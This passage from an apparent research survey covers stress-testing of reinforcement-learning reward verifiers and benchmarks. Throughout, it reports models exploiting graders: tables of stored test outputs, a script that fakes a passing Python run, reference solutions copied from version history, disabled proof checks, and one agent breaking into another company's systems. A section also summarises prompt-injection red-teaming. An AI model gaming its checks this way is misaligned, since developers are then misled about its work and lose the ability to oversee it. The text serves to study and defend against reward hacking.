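Bercovich and colleagues don't report how many tasks only one of the three models exploited, so we can't tell how much each attacker added. They offer some indirect evidence that the models cheat in different ways. They removed the attacker's commentary from each attempt and had a monitoring model score the rest for suspiciousness. The monitor ranked a GPT-5.4 exploit as more suspicious than an honest attempt about 95% of the time, but a Gemini exploit only 88% of the time. Two attackers can have different styles and still exploit the same flaw, so this is weak evidence that the models find different flaws.

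Zeng and colleagues report results for each attacker separately, which puts some limits on the overlap. After they had hardened 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Opus 5 exploited 18 of them without seeing the verifier's source code, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited 13 each. Together, the three could have exploited as few as 18 tasks if the other two found nothing new, or as many as 44 if no two models exploited the same task, which is more than twice Opus 5's total.

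Their results on the hardened SETA tasks are more revealing, because Gemini exploited about 65 of the 155 tasks (41.9%) and Sol about 48 (31.0%). Gemini therefore exploited at least 17 tasks that Sol did not, even though Sol solves more of the tasks honestly. This is direct evidence that a model that is weaker overall can find exploits that a stronger one misses. But each model had only three attempts per task, so Sol might have exploited some of those 17 tasks with more attempts. Sol also judged which attempts counted as exploits, including its own, and any leniency towards itself would exaggerate the difference.

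The papers disagree about how many tasks in the original audit were exploitable.

| Paper | Tasks attacked | Exploitable | Exploitable in Terminal Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 1,968 | 323 | 13 of 89 |
| Bercovich and colleagues | 1,860 | 331 | 14 of 89 |
| Zeng and colleagues | 1,860 | 409 | 47 of 89 |

The two totals for tasks attacked differ because some of the benchmarks share tasks, and the total of 1,968 counts 108 of them twice. The difference between 13 or 14 exploitable tasks in Terminal Bench 2.0 and 47 is unexplained, so the share of that benchmark these attackers could exploit is uncertain by a factor of more than three. All three papers name the same three attackers and report the same 3,632 successful attacks. Zhong and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues also agree on 238 exploitable tasks from SETA, so they disagree only about the Terminal Bench family,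 where Zhong and colleagues count 85 and Zeng and colleagues count 171. Zeng and colleagues can't simply have included the unconfirmed cases, because their total of 409 exceeds the 395 candidates.

### Estimating what every attacker missed

The overlap between the exploits that different attackers find can also help a tester estimate how many remain. Biologists use a similar method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then count how many marked fish appear in a second catch. If most of the second catch is marked, few fish have escaped both catches. If two attackers find n₁ and n₂ exploits, with m in common, the estimated total is n₁n₂/m.

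In Rajan's three runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 exploited 28, 29 and 28 of 49 software repair tasks. It exploited 35 tasks in at least one run and 29 in at least two, so it exploited 21 in all three runs, 8 in exactly two and 6 in exactly one.

Suppose there are N tasks that the attacker can exploit, and it exploits each with the same probability p in any run. The expected numbers are then

exactly one run: 3Np(1 − p)²

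exactly two runs: 3Np²(1 − p)

no run: N(1 − p)³.

Squaring the first and dividing by three times the second gives the third. The estimated number of exploitable tasks that all three runs missed is therefore

6² / (3 × 8) = 1.5.

This is a version of the Chao estimator, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. Because some tasks are surely harder to exploit than others, the formula gives a lower bound on the expected number missed. It suggests that Sonnet 5.5 could exploit at least 36 or 37 of the 49 tasks.

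The estimate uses the overlap between runs to correct for luck. One run would have found 28 or 29 exploitable tasks. The overlap shows that this count was too low and that three runs were nearly enough for this attacker.

The overlap formula can't correct for the attacker's limits. If the attacker has no chance of exploiting a task, that task is missing from every run's results, so it doesn't affect the overlap. Suppose Rajan had run the older Sonnet 4 three times and it had exploited the same 11 tasks each time. The formula would have estimated that it missed none, yet Sonnet 5.5 exploited at least 17 others.

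Using different models as the attackers doesn't remove the problem if they share a blind spot. Suppose there are 100 exploits, and neither of two attackers can find 20 of them. If each attacker finds 50 of the other 80, they will have about 31 in common by chance. The estimated total is then 50 × 50 / 31, or about 80, which is correct for the exploits the two attackers can find but leaves out the other 20.

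The estimate is too low when attackers tend to find the same easy exploits, because their findings overlap more than they would by chance. It is too high when attackers specialize in different skills, because their findings overlap less than they would by chance. Rajan's data are also counts of tasks, not exploits, so even a perfect estimate would not show how many further exploits each task contains.

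### Choosing the attackers

A larger ensemble needs a larger budget or leaves each attacker with fewer attempts. Suppose only one of five models can find a certain exploit, and it succeeds on average once in 1,000 attempts. If that model makes all 3,000 attempts in the budget, it has a 95% chance of finding the exploit. If the five models share the attempts equally, the chance falls to 45%. But a tester who doesn't know which model can find the exploit might give the whole budget to one of the other four, and then the chance is zero.

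The choice of models matters more than their number. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study in which combining language models made them fail together less often, but reliability improved less than half as much as it would have if the models failed independently. The gain depended mostly on which models the researchers combined.

The usual measures of how much models differ are unreliable guides for testers who want to choose a varied set of attackers. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) examined five of these measures in groups of three models that voted on answers. After adjusting for capability, most of the measures no longer reliably predicted how much voting helped. The exception was the measure of how often pairs of models failed on the same questions.

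Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a possible alternative in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compressed 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, reasoning that if two models' answers compress well together, similar processes probably produced them. Pairs that looked more different by this measure shared fewer wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. Shared failure, adjusted for chance, fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar. The relationship held on all ten benchmarks after adjusting for capability, but it was weak, and even the least similar pairs failed together more often than by chance. A tester could use this method to shortlist attackers without running any attacks.

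Varying the method of attack may help more than varying the model. Software engineers learned a similar lesson from multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program so that one version can make up for faults in another. Knight and Leveson found that the versions did not fail independently, as *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) recounts. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, later theory by Littlewood and Miller shows that well-chosen differences in method can do better. Rajan's script for corrupting correct answers fits this idea, since it caught flaws that the model attackers had missed. Human testers might also add variety, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people's.

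The tester can measure the joint failures of any mix of attackers by planting known flaws in some verifiers and counting how many none of the attackers find. If five attackers all miss the same 10 of 50 planted flaws, the ensemble has a serious blind spot, however well its members do individually. If every planted flaw is caught by at least one attacker, the tester can be 95% confident that the ensemble misses less than about 6% of flaws like the planted ones. The flaws that worry a developer most may be unlike the planted ones, because testers can only plant flaws they have thought of.

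## Combining human and AI testers

Human testers might notice flaws that every available model misses and that nobody has thought to plant. How much they help depends on whether they are finding results that earn a high proxy reward or recognizing whether those results violate the designer's intent. Plausibly, people now add little to finding exploits but are still needed to recognize them.

A person who searches for exploits alongside AI testers adds one more attacker to the ensemble, and even one new exploit improves the test. But when a person and a model judge the same result, they may disagree. Someone then has to choose between their answers, and bad choices can make the team less accurate than the better judge would be alone.

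### Human testers against automated ones

The most direct comparison of human and AI testers involves attacks on models, not rewards. Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a 2025 challenge in which people tried to make an AI agent act against its user by hiding instructions in material the agent would read, such as the output of a tool. They removed the human attacks, had models write new ones and tried these on the same target, GPT-5.1. GPT-Red, which OpenAI had trained for such attacks, succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

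GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the people when it had to write an attack without trying it on the target. It did much better when it could query the target and revise its attack. Much of the automated advantage therefore seems to come from repeating attempts quickly and with little effort, which a model attacking a frozen verifier can also do.

Success rates don't show whether GPT-Red finds all the attacks that people find, because people may have succeeded in some scenarios where GPT-Red failed. A large gap seems unlikely, because GPT-5.6, whose training included GPT-Red's attacks, later resisted every human attack from the challenge, after manual correction of one grading error. But people wrote those attacks for earlier models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. The challenge also fixed the scenarios and goals in advance, which left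 little room for new kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't consider.

### What people found that automated testers missed

The nearest example for attacks on verifiers is the hacker-fixer loop of Zhong and colleagues. Its repairs worked less well against exploits that human researchers had published, so people had evidently found some exploits that the loop missed. A stronger attacker than Gemini 3 Flash might have found them too.

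OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of 731 long software tasks, in which reviewers read the tasks instead of attacking them. An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final judgement. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each task. The agent-assisted review identified 200 broken tasks, and the engineers identified 249.

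The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little, a flaw that lets exploits through. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark (about 69 tasks), compared with 4.1% (about 30 tasks) for the agents. The engineers may have been better at seeing what the tests left out, or they may have used a looser standard. Trying to exploit the disputed tasks would help show which explanation is right.

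Human review can also miss many flaws. Annotators screened SWE-bench Verified for unclear descriptions and unfair tests before its release. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a later audit of 138 of its tasks, chosen because the model o3 did not solve them consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that rejected correct work, so this is only indirect evidence about exploits. But it shows that a model's failures can direct people to problems that earlier reviewers missed.

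### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later combined models and people on a larger scale in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. AI agents looked for flaws, and engineers decided which were real. One agent compared each task's instructions with its tests and reference solution. Four combinations of model and software also attempted every task, and a model judge examined their failures to see whether the task was at fault. This second check found 39 tasks that looked flawed but that the comparison had missed.

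The agents flagged 200 tasks. Twenty-three engineers then spent 404 hours, about two per flagged task, deciding which flags were correct, and rejected the flags on 45 tasks. When an engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original or its solution had to solve the task from the new text. After a final review of the whole benchmark, the project had repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89.

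Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 of the remaining 642 tasks. The model had one attempt at each task without seeing the tests and one after reading them, and it exploited 23 tasks. One of its programs, which was supposed to rewrite queries, contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that rejected only the two arguments used in the tests.

With a sample of 100, the true rate for this attacker could be from about 16% to 32%. Models classified the patches as right or wrong, but each exploit also failed an additional test that the reference solution passed. On another 35 tasks, the attacker produced a passing patch that Rajan could not classify.

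The engineers' 404 hours of expert work mostly addressed a problem other than preventing exploits. In 119 of the repaired tasks, for example, the main change was to state a requirement that the tests enforced but the instructions had left out. The engineers wrote no new tests, and they usually discarded a task if its tests were too weak, as they did with 33 tasks. Even if a task can be solved honestly from its new instructions, its tests may still accept an exploit.

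The project did close some exploits in the shared grading system. The old verifier ran in the agent's own workspace, so an agent could earn full reward by replacing Python with a script that printed a pass. The new verifier applies the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the codebase. This doesn't address Rajan's attacks, which succeeded because of what the tests failed to check.

Rajan attacked only the repaired benchmark, so we don't know how many more tasks the same attacker could have exploited before the repairs. But the result shows that expert review can leave many flaws that a model finds in one or two attempts. It supports using models to find exploits and people to judge them, and starting the attacks before anyone declares the repairs finished.

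### How a tester recognizes an exploit

Using models both to write tests and to judge them is risky because a model judge can be confidently wrong. Rajan tested this on repairs to SWE-bench Verified. One model wrote new tests meant to block known exploits, and a judge model decided whether each test would work. The judge approved 92 test-exploit pairs. Rajan then ran the tests to check whether they passed the reference solution and failed the exploit, as a useful test must.

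This gave a clear answer in 61 cases, and the judge was right in 31 of them. In 14 of the others, the new test rejected the reference solution, and in the remaining 16 it accepted the exploit as well. When Rajan first removed tests that rejected the reference, the judge was right in 26 of 42 cases. Without that filter, the judge reported that 7 of 8 exploitable tasks had been repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

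Running the programs settles these cases because the tester can observe what the judge has to predict from reading code, which is how two programs will behave on a particular test. The reference solution is essential because a test that rejects the exploit may reject everything. The judge's poor record comes from repairs to only a few tasks, using models from one company, so newer judges might do better. But there is little reason to rely on any judge's prediction when the code is so easy to run.

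A reference solution doesn't settle every question about the designer's intent, so deciding which differences from it matter still takes judgement. In Rajan's audit of passing DeepSWE patches, running the code showed that 542 gave a different answer from the reference on a requirement stated in the task. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of these patches were wrong. A stricter review of the 47 confirmed 12, called 20 harmless and could not decide on the other 15.

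The reference can also differ from what the task asked for. In Rajan's audit of the patches used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, 15 of the harmless differences arose because the patch followed the written task more closely than the reference did. A tester who assumed the reference was exactly what the designer wanted would have penalized those patches for following instructions.

The hardest training tasks may have no reference solution, because nobody has solved them. A tester can still run a proposed solution on more inputs and check properties that any correct answer must have. For example, a program that sorts a list must return the same items in sorted order. A proof checker can check mathematical proofs, but this checking also needs testing. Rajan found a task in Terminal-Bench 4.1 that accepted a false proof after the attacker used a custom command to disable part of the checking.

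When no such check is available, the tester has to rely on a human or model judge. Models may be good enough for blatant exploits, since Zhong and colleagues found no false alarms when they checked their judge by hand. It is less clear that models can judge subtler cases, since two of Rajan's model reviewers disagreed on whether 36 of the same 169 patches were wrong.

There is little evidence that people would do better. Before Rajan ran the comparison, a person read 20 of Sonnet 4's passing patches and correctly identified which ones behaved like the reference. But 18 of them behaved differently, so someone who called all 20 different would have been right 18 times.

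### Missing information about what people want

One argument for keeping people involved is that stress tests are limited more by information about the true reward than by optimization power. A policy learns a little about the proxy from every scored attempt, but the developer has to rely on people judging examples to learn about the true reward. People can judge only a small fraction of the results a policy could produce.

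If this is right, a stronger attacker would solve only part of the problem. It could find more high-scoring results, but someone would still have to decide which were exploits. Training the verifier against an equally powerful attacker has the same limitation, because both may converge on the same wrong interpretation of the task. More computation can't determine which of two reasonable interpretations the designer intended.

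*If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) reports 41 sessions, about 7% of the total, in which users rejected work that every automated critic had approved. In some cases the system had correctly done what the user asked, but the user had meant something else. In others the user disliked the style. The critics lacked the information to predict these objections, so more capable critics would probably not have helped much.

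One reply to this argument is that checking a solution is often easier than producing one. A model may also learn a broad sense of what people want from relatively few examples and apply it to cases that nobody has labelled. Each human judgement could then be worth far more than one of the policy's scores, and a judge might keep up with an equally capable policy. This could work for some time but still fail under much stronger optimization, because the number of attempts can grow much faster than the number of human judgements.

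Judges already have the information they need to recognize many current exploits. They don't need to ask the designer whether a table of 16 test queries is an acceptable program. In the Hugging Face incident, any reasonable judge would have known that breaking into another company's systems was not part of the task, but the scorer checked only the answers, so that knowledge did not affect the score.

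The argument is stronger for borderline results, such as an estimate that is a third too high or one of the 15 patches that Rajan's final review could not classify. Even in these cases, reviewers may be unsure because they don't know enough about the code, and more investigation would help. If they are unsure what the designer wants, asking the designer is the quickest way to find out.

People don't have time to review everything. The SWE-Bench Pro engineers spent 404 hours, an average of about 33 minutes per task across the whole benchmark. At that rate, a training set of 50,000 tasks would take one person about 27,600 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work. Models therefore have to filter the results first. If the filter mistakes an exploit for legitimate work, no person will see it unless the developer also has people check a random sample.

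### When a team beats its stronger member

Experiments on other tasks give some idea of how well people and AI systems judge together. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same with 420 papers on generative AI. They measured differences in performance by Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

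| Comparison | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI helped people on average, but the teams did worse than their better member working alone. The newer analysis relied on AI agents to find papers and extract results, with only small checks by people. Its comparison of teams with their better member used only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because few experiments tested the AI alone. The two analyses still agree, though they share almost no studies.

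The 2024 analysis found that human-AI teams beat both members when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from one experiment in which the AI was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the team 69%, which was worse than the AI.

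A simple calculation shows why a strong AI is hard to improve on. Suppose the AI judge is right with probability a. A person reviewing its verdicts corrects a wrong one with probability c and overturns a right one with probability w. The team's accuracy is

a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c,

which is higher than the AI's only if

c / w > a / (1 − a).

If the AI is right 73% of the time, the person must be at least 2.7 times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to overturn a right one, or the team will be less accurate than the AI alone. The minimum ratio rises to 9 at 90% accuracy and to 99 at 99%. A person whose judgement stays the same will therefore eventually make the team worse as the AI improves.

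Recent experiments suggest that it is already hard to improve accuracy by combining human and AI answers. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of items. A perfect method of choosing between their answers could therefore have raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone, but choosing according to their confidence raised it by 0.4.

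*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ et al., 2026) found a larger opportunity across eight datasets relevant to AI oversight, with 416 human raters. But on average, its methods of combining answers did little better than the better source alone. Raters with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even in cases where their overall accuracy rose. Assistance can therefore lower c, the quantity in the formula that makes human review worthwhile.

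These studies mostly count all errors equally, but a developer may care more about a missed exploit than a false alarm. Suppose a model judge misses 10% of exploits, a person misses 30%, and their misses are independent. If the developer rejects every result that either of them calls an exploit, together they miss only 3%. The developer also rejects every honest result that either one wrongly suspects, so adding the person can improve the screening while lowering its overall accuracy.

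Dividing the work can also help. In the 2026 analysis, teams tended to do better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain this. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes a similar division in a laboratory. Across three experiments, the human caught between 8% and 18% of the errors the team corrected, often ones that required scientific judgement, but made only one of the repairs.

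People also need to find out when they are wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the studies behind the 2024 analysis. Teams tended to do better when people received feedback on the outcomes. AI explanations were associated with better teamwork when people also got this feedback, and with worse teamwork when they didn't. The evidence is tentative, but a stress test can easily provide such feedback when running the code shows whether a suspected exploit was real.

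People will probably contribute less to finding exploits as automated attackers improve, though discovering a single new class of exploit could still justify their involvement. Their knowledge of what they want should stay useful for longer, because a more capable model doesn't automatically know which of two reasonable aims its developer had in mind. But people can use that knowledge only if they understand the result they are judging, and they will need models' help with this as exploits grow more complex.

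*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied people who checked facts with an AI assistant. People relied on the assistant too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation. Their trust was more appropriate when it showed only search results and evidence. An AI tester could likewise show engineers only the evidence for an exploit. An engineer who sees the program with 16 stored queries fail on a seventeenth can recognize the problem without trusting a model's verdict.

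## Extrapolating from weaker models to the strongest one

People and current models can report only the exploits they find. A developer worried about a policy that doesn't exist yet might instead measure how exploitation changes from weaker models to stronger ones and extend the trend. These models are the rungs of a capability ladder, and the developer wants to predict exploitation at the next rung up, which is the fully trained policy.

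### What a ladder can measure

To estimate how well the strongest model could exploit rewards, a tester can tell a series of increasingly capable models to cheat, record the share of rewards each one exploits, and extrapolate. This assumes that skill will keep growing as it did across the weaker models, and that the strongest model will try as hard as they did. A model that refuses to cheat, or solves the task honestly as Claude Opus 4.6 often did, exploits a smaller share than predicted even if it has the predicted skill.

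Testing a series of increasingly strong policies measures propensity, because the tester gives each model the task and counts how often it exploits the reward unprompted. To extrapolate from these counts, the tester must also assume that developers will shape the next model's habits as they shaped earlier ones. This is a strong assumption, since a single sentence in the prompt can change how often a model exploits the reward.

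The tester can also use a single model and increase the number of attempts or tasks, as in the over-optimization curves for best-of-n sampling. This works only if later attempts come from the same model under the same conditions, and the first training update changes the model.

### Sudden drops in true reward

The worry that such trends can break comes largely from Pan and colleagues, who studied nine flawed proxies across road traffic, pandemic response, blood glucose control and an Atari game. They varied how capable the policies were by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation accuracy. The largest networks were between a hundred and ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on the environment.

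Optimizing five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward. For four of those, the drop came suddenly at a certain network size, along with a change in behaviour. Pan and colleagues call this a phase transition.

The car that stops on the motorway ramp is one example. Stopping raises the average speed because there are far more cars on the main road than joining it. A tester who had studied only the smaller networks would have seen cars merge.

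In the pandemic simulation, the proxy counted public health and the economy but left out the political downside of restrictions. Larger networks learned to impose restrictions earlier, before intensive care units filled up. This kept both infections and the average level of restrictions low, so the proxy reward rose. But the rules were also strict when the public could see little sign of disease, which the true reward penalized.

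Checking whether the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated would have given little warning. In most environments, they still were across runs of the trained policy, even where optimization had lowered the true reward. The motorway case was the exception. Pan and colleagues concluded that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety.

Their networks were tiny and their environments simple, so the experiments show that such drops can happen but not how often to expect them in language models. There are some signs of thresholds in language models too. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* found visible exploitation only in models that had also developed a measurable ability to predict what the evaluator would accept. The exploitation rate was 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.65 at 14 billion. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, exploitation was rare on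 tasks with one or two linked steps, rose moderately up to four, and jumped at five. The paper attributes the jump to the structure of the tasks.

### Why a good fit can miss the drop

An invented example shows how a smooth trend can hide a sudden change. Suppose every policy has an honest plan and an exploit, and uses whichever earns more proxy reward. The honest plan's true reward equals its proxy reward, while the exploit's true reward is always 10.

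| Rung | Proxy reward of honest plan | Proxy reward of exploit | Proxy reward earned | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 14 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 54 | 26 | 54 | 54 |
| 3 | 58 | 38 | 58 | 58 |
| 4 | 62 | 50 | 62 | 62 |
| 5 | 66 | 62 | 66 | 66 |
| 6 | 70 | 74 | 74 | 10 |

A straight line fits the true rewards of the first five rungs perfectly and predicts 70 for the sixth, but the actual value is 10. The proxy reward is 74, which looks slightly better than expected. Adding more rungs below the first or fitting a more sophisticated curve wouldn't help, because no policy on the lower rungs uses the exploit.

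The exploit's score rises by 12 points per rung while the honest plan's score rises by 4, so a tester who knew both could predict that the exploit would overtake the honest plan at the sixth rung. The tester can get the exploit's score by telling each model to cheat. Testers can therefore use a ladder of attackers to predict a jump that they would miss with a ladder of policies, as long as the weaker models can carry out the exploit, even badly. If the exploit earned nothing until the sixth rung, testers could not predict the jump from either ladder.

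### Why recent measurements disagree

Recent studies of language models seem to disagree. *SpecBench* found that stronger models have smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests. Its 30 tasks range from writing a small parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. A database might pass separate tests for joining tables and grouping rows but fail on a query that does both.

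Failures of this kind made up much of the gap, and deliberate exploits were rare. The trend therefore mostly shows that stronger models build software whose parts work together. That is good news for a developer whose tests are incomplete, but it is weak evidence of how well the models could cheat if they tried.

In one of the deliberate exploits, an agent asked to write a C compiler produced a 2,900-line table of stored outputs, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the table over a genuine compiler that had passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

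In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave ten models 154 hard programming-contest problems in a workspace where the models could read and edit the test files. They found no significant trend in exploitation by release date overall, and a falling trend among Anthropic's reasoning models. But the problems stayed the same while the models improved, so cheating became less necessary with each new model. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule out that exploitation has moved to harder tasks.

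Two findings make this plausible. In a separate comparison of commercial coding agents, OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of nine problems whose tests rejected some valid solutions, but on only 0.7% of the 145 ordinary problems. Roth and colleagues found that most models exploited the study's games more as the games got harder. A fairer ladder of policies might give each model tasks it solves honestly about half the time, so that the tasks are equally hard for every model.

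Difficulty can't explain every change, though. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,810 passing attempts on five benchmarks for signs of deliberate exploitation. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, it compared models only on tasks that every model in the comparison had passed. The share of tasks with a confirmed exploit rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, and from 2% for GPT-5.1 to 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11% for Claude Fable 5.1 and to zero for GPT-6 Astra. Many of the exploits involved finding the reference solution in the project's version history.

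These comparisons are rough. The models did not all have the same access to the version history or the internet, and people checked only 39 of the judgements. There is also a selection effect, because a model that stops exploiting a task may fail it, which removes the task from the count. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, which had exploited 12 of those 13. But on the 36 tasks both models passed, Fable 5 exploited 67% and Fable 5.1 exploited 11%, so selection explains only a small part of the fall in the exploitation rate.

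Measurements of the ability to exploit verifiers show a different pattern. Before Zeng and colleagues hardened the verifiers of their 102 Terminal Bench tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro could exploit 37% of the tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol 69% and Claude Opus 5 87%. The models rank in the same order by how often their honest attempts succeed. Rajan's comparison of two Claude models suggests the same pattern.

| Source | What it measures | Change in stronger or newer models |
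|---|---|---|
| *SpecBench* | Gap between visible and held-out tests | Falls |
| Gabor and colleagues | Unprompted exploitation of fixed problems | No clear trend |
| Luo and colleagues | Unprompted exploitation of passed tasks | Rises, then falls sharply |
| Zeng and colleagues | Exploitation when told to cheat | Rises |

Most of the conflict disappears if ability rises with general skill while propensity depends heavily on how developers finish training their models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports the claim about propensity. Models given broad safety and helpfulness training almost never exploited its tasks, while models trained mainly with reinforcement learning for reasoning did so more often. DeepSeek-V3 exploited fewer than 1% of tasks in every category, and *SpecBench* reports an overall increase from adding reinforcement learning of 0.6% to 13.9%.

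The explanation is incomplete, because none of these studies measured both ability and propensity across the same series of increasingly capable models. Luo and colleagues did not tell Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra to cheat. Both models can presumably still read a project's version history, but the data don't show whether they would exploit the tasks if asked, which a developer would want to know before training either model further.

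The three models in the hardening experiment are also hard to compare by capability alone, because they come from three companies and differ in many other ways. When they could read the verifier's source code, Gemini and Sol succeeded in almost the same share of attempts. Opus 5 exploited all 102 tasks, so these tasks could not distinguish it from an even better attacker.

Even if reward exploitation falls consistently as models get larger, it may not reach zero, and the trend may reverse. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that work with images as well as text, larger models exploited their rewards less. The lowest rate, at 32 billion parameters with an improved reward, was still 11.9%.

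A remedy can also work on small models and backfire on large ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examined training models to respond consistently. This reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs with models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. With 70-billion-parameter models, it reduced reward hacking in none of the ten runs, and the rate rose by 23 percentage points on average. The paper suggests that larger models carry out exploits more coherently, which makes the behaviour harder to disturb.

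### Simulating a training run

Deng and colleagues tried to predict when exploitation would take over during training. Their 325 recorded runs covered 33 recipes, which varied the starting model, the order of the problems, the number of attempts at each problem and the learning rate. In most runs, the prompt mentioned a function that would test the solution but didn't show it. The model could write its own version that accepted anything. In 20 runs, the prompt showed a few example tests and asked for the shortest code that would pass them, which encouraged the model to hard-code the answers.

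Their simulator, SimHack, ignores the network and tracks only behaviour. For each problem, it stores the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, an exploit or something else. At each step it draws a batch of outcomes from these probabilities, then updates them roughly as follows:

Sₜ₊₁ ∝ α(Bₜ) ⊙ Sₜ + β(Bₜ).

Here Sₜ is the table of probabilities at step t, Bₜ is the batch of outcomes, and ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The α term strengthens or weakens tendencies that already exist, and the β term adds new ones. Both terms apply to every problem, so an exploit that earns reward on one problem can make exploits more likely on others. The team estimates α and β from reference runs.

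The simulator changes the odds of each behaviour instead of the probabilities. Suppose an attempt has a 5% chance of being correct, a 1% chance of being an exploit and a 94% chance of being something else. If an update multiplies the odds of an exploit relative to "something else" by five, exploits rise to 4.8% and become as common as correct answers.

The team fitted the simulator to ten runs of one recipe on a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted when exploitation would begin in a model with 4 billion parameters under each of eight recipes, and compared the predictions with ten real runs per recipe. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3% on average. The correlation between the predicted and actual order of the recipes was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect ranking.

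The simulator predicted onset better than real runs did. Using five runs of a recipe to predict the other five gave an average error of 23.5% and a rank correlation of 0.67. Onset varies so much between repeated runs that five don't reliably predict the typical one.

The 11.3% figure includes one recipe with an error of exactly zero for both methods. This is probably because its runs never reached onset, in which case the team recorded the final step. The other seven recipes average 12.9%, with individual errors between 8% and 19%.

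The step up in scale was less than sevenfold. The team also measured the larger model's starting behavior directly, so the simulator didn't have to predict it. Their data include 1,024 attempts by the untrained model at each of 992 problems, about a million in total and some 17 times as many as in an average training run. The experiment therefore tests whether small models can be used to predict how training spreads an exploit, but not whether they can be used to predict which exploits a larger model will be able to find.

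The forecast also covers only known kinds of exploits that can be detected. The reference and target runs used problems from the same pool, and the team had written a detector for each loophole. An attempt using an unfamiliar exploit might count as "something else", and the simulator would have no runs to learn from about how that exploit spreads.

Within those limits, the forecasts are useful. The team used them to choose four new orders for the problems, and in real training, exploitation became dominant 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The loophole was still there, but a developer could finish a short run before most attempts exploited it. Starting with easy problems tended to make exploitation begin earlier, perhaps because this groups the hard problems at the end, where there are few honest successes to compete with exploits.

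### Forecasting rare behaviour

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studies a different kind of extrapolation. A company may test a model on 1,000 prompts and then deploy it to answer millions. The paper tries to predict how bad the worst of those millions would be, even if no test prompt had caused a failure.

For each prompt, they estimate the probability p that one answer will show a given behaviour, such as instructions for making a dangerous chemical. They then convert it to a score,

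ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. Let ψₙ be the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b,

where a and b are constants. The team fits a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it to larger values of n.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one in a million chance of causing the behaviour, and the worst in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The logarithm of the probability has shrunk in magnitude by a third. If this trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 would then cause the behaviour about 0.2% of the time, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7% of the time. Probabilities that look negligible in small samples can therefore be used to predict much higher ones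 in larger samples.

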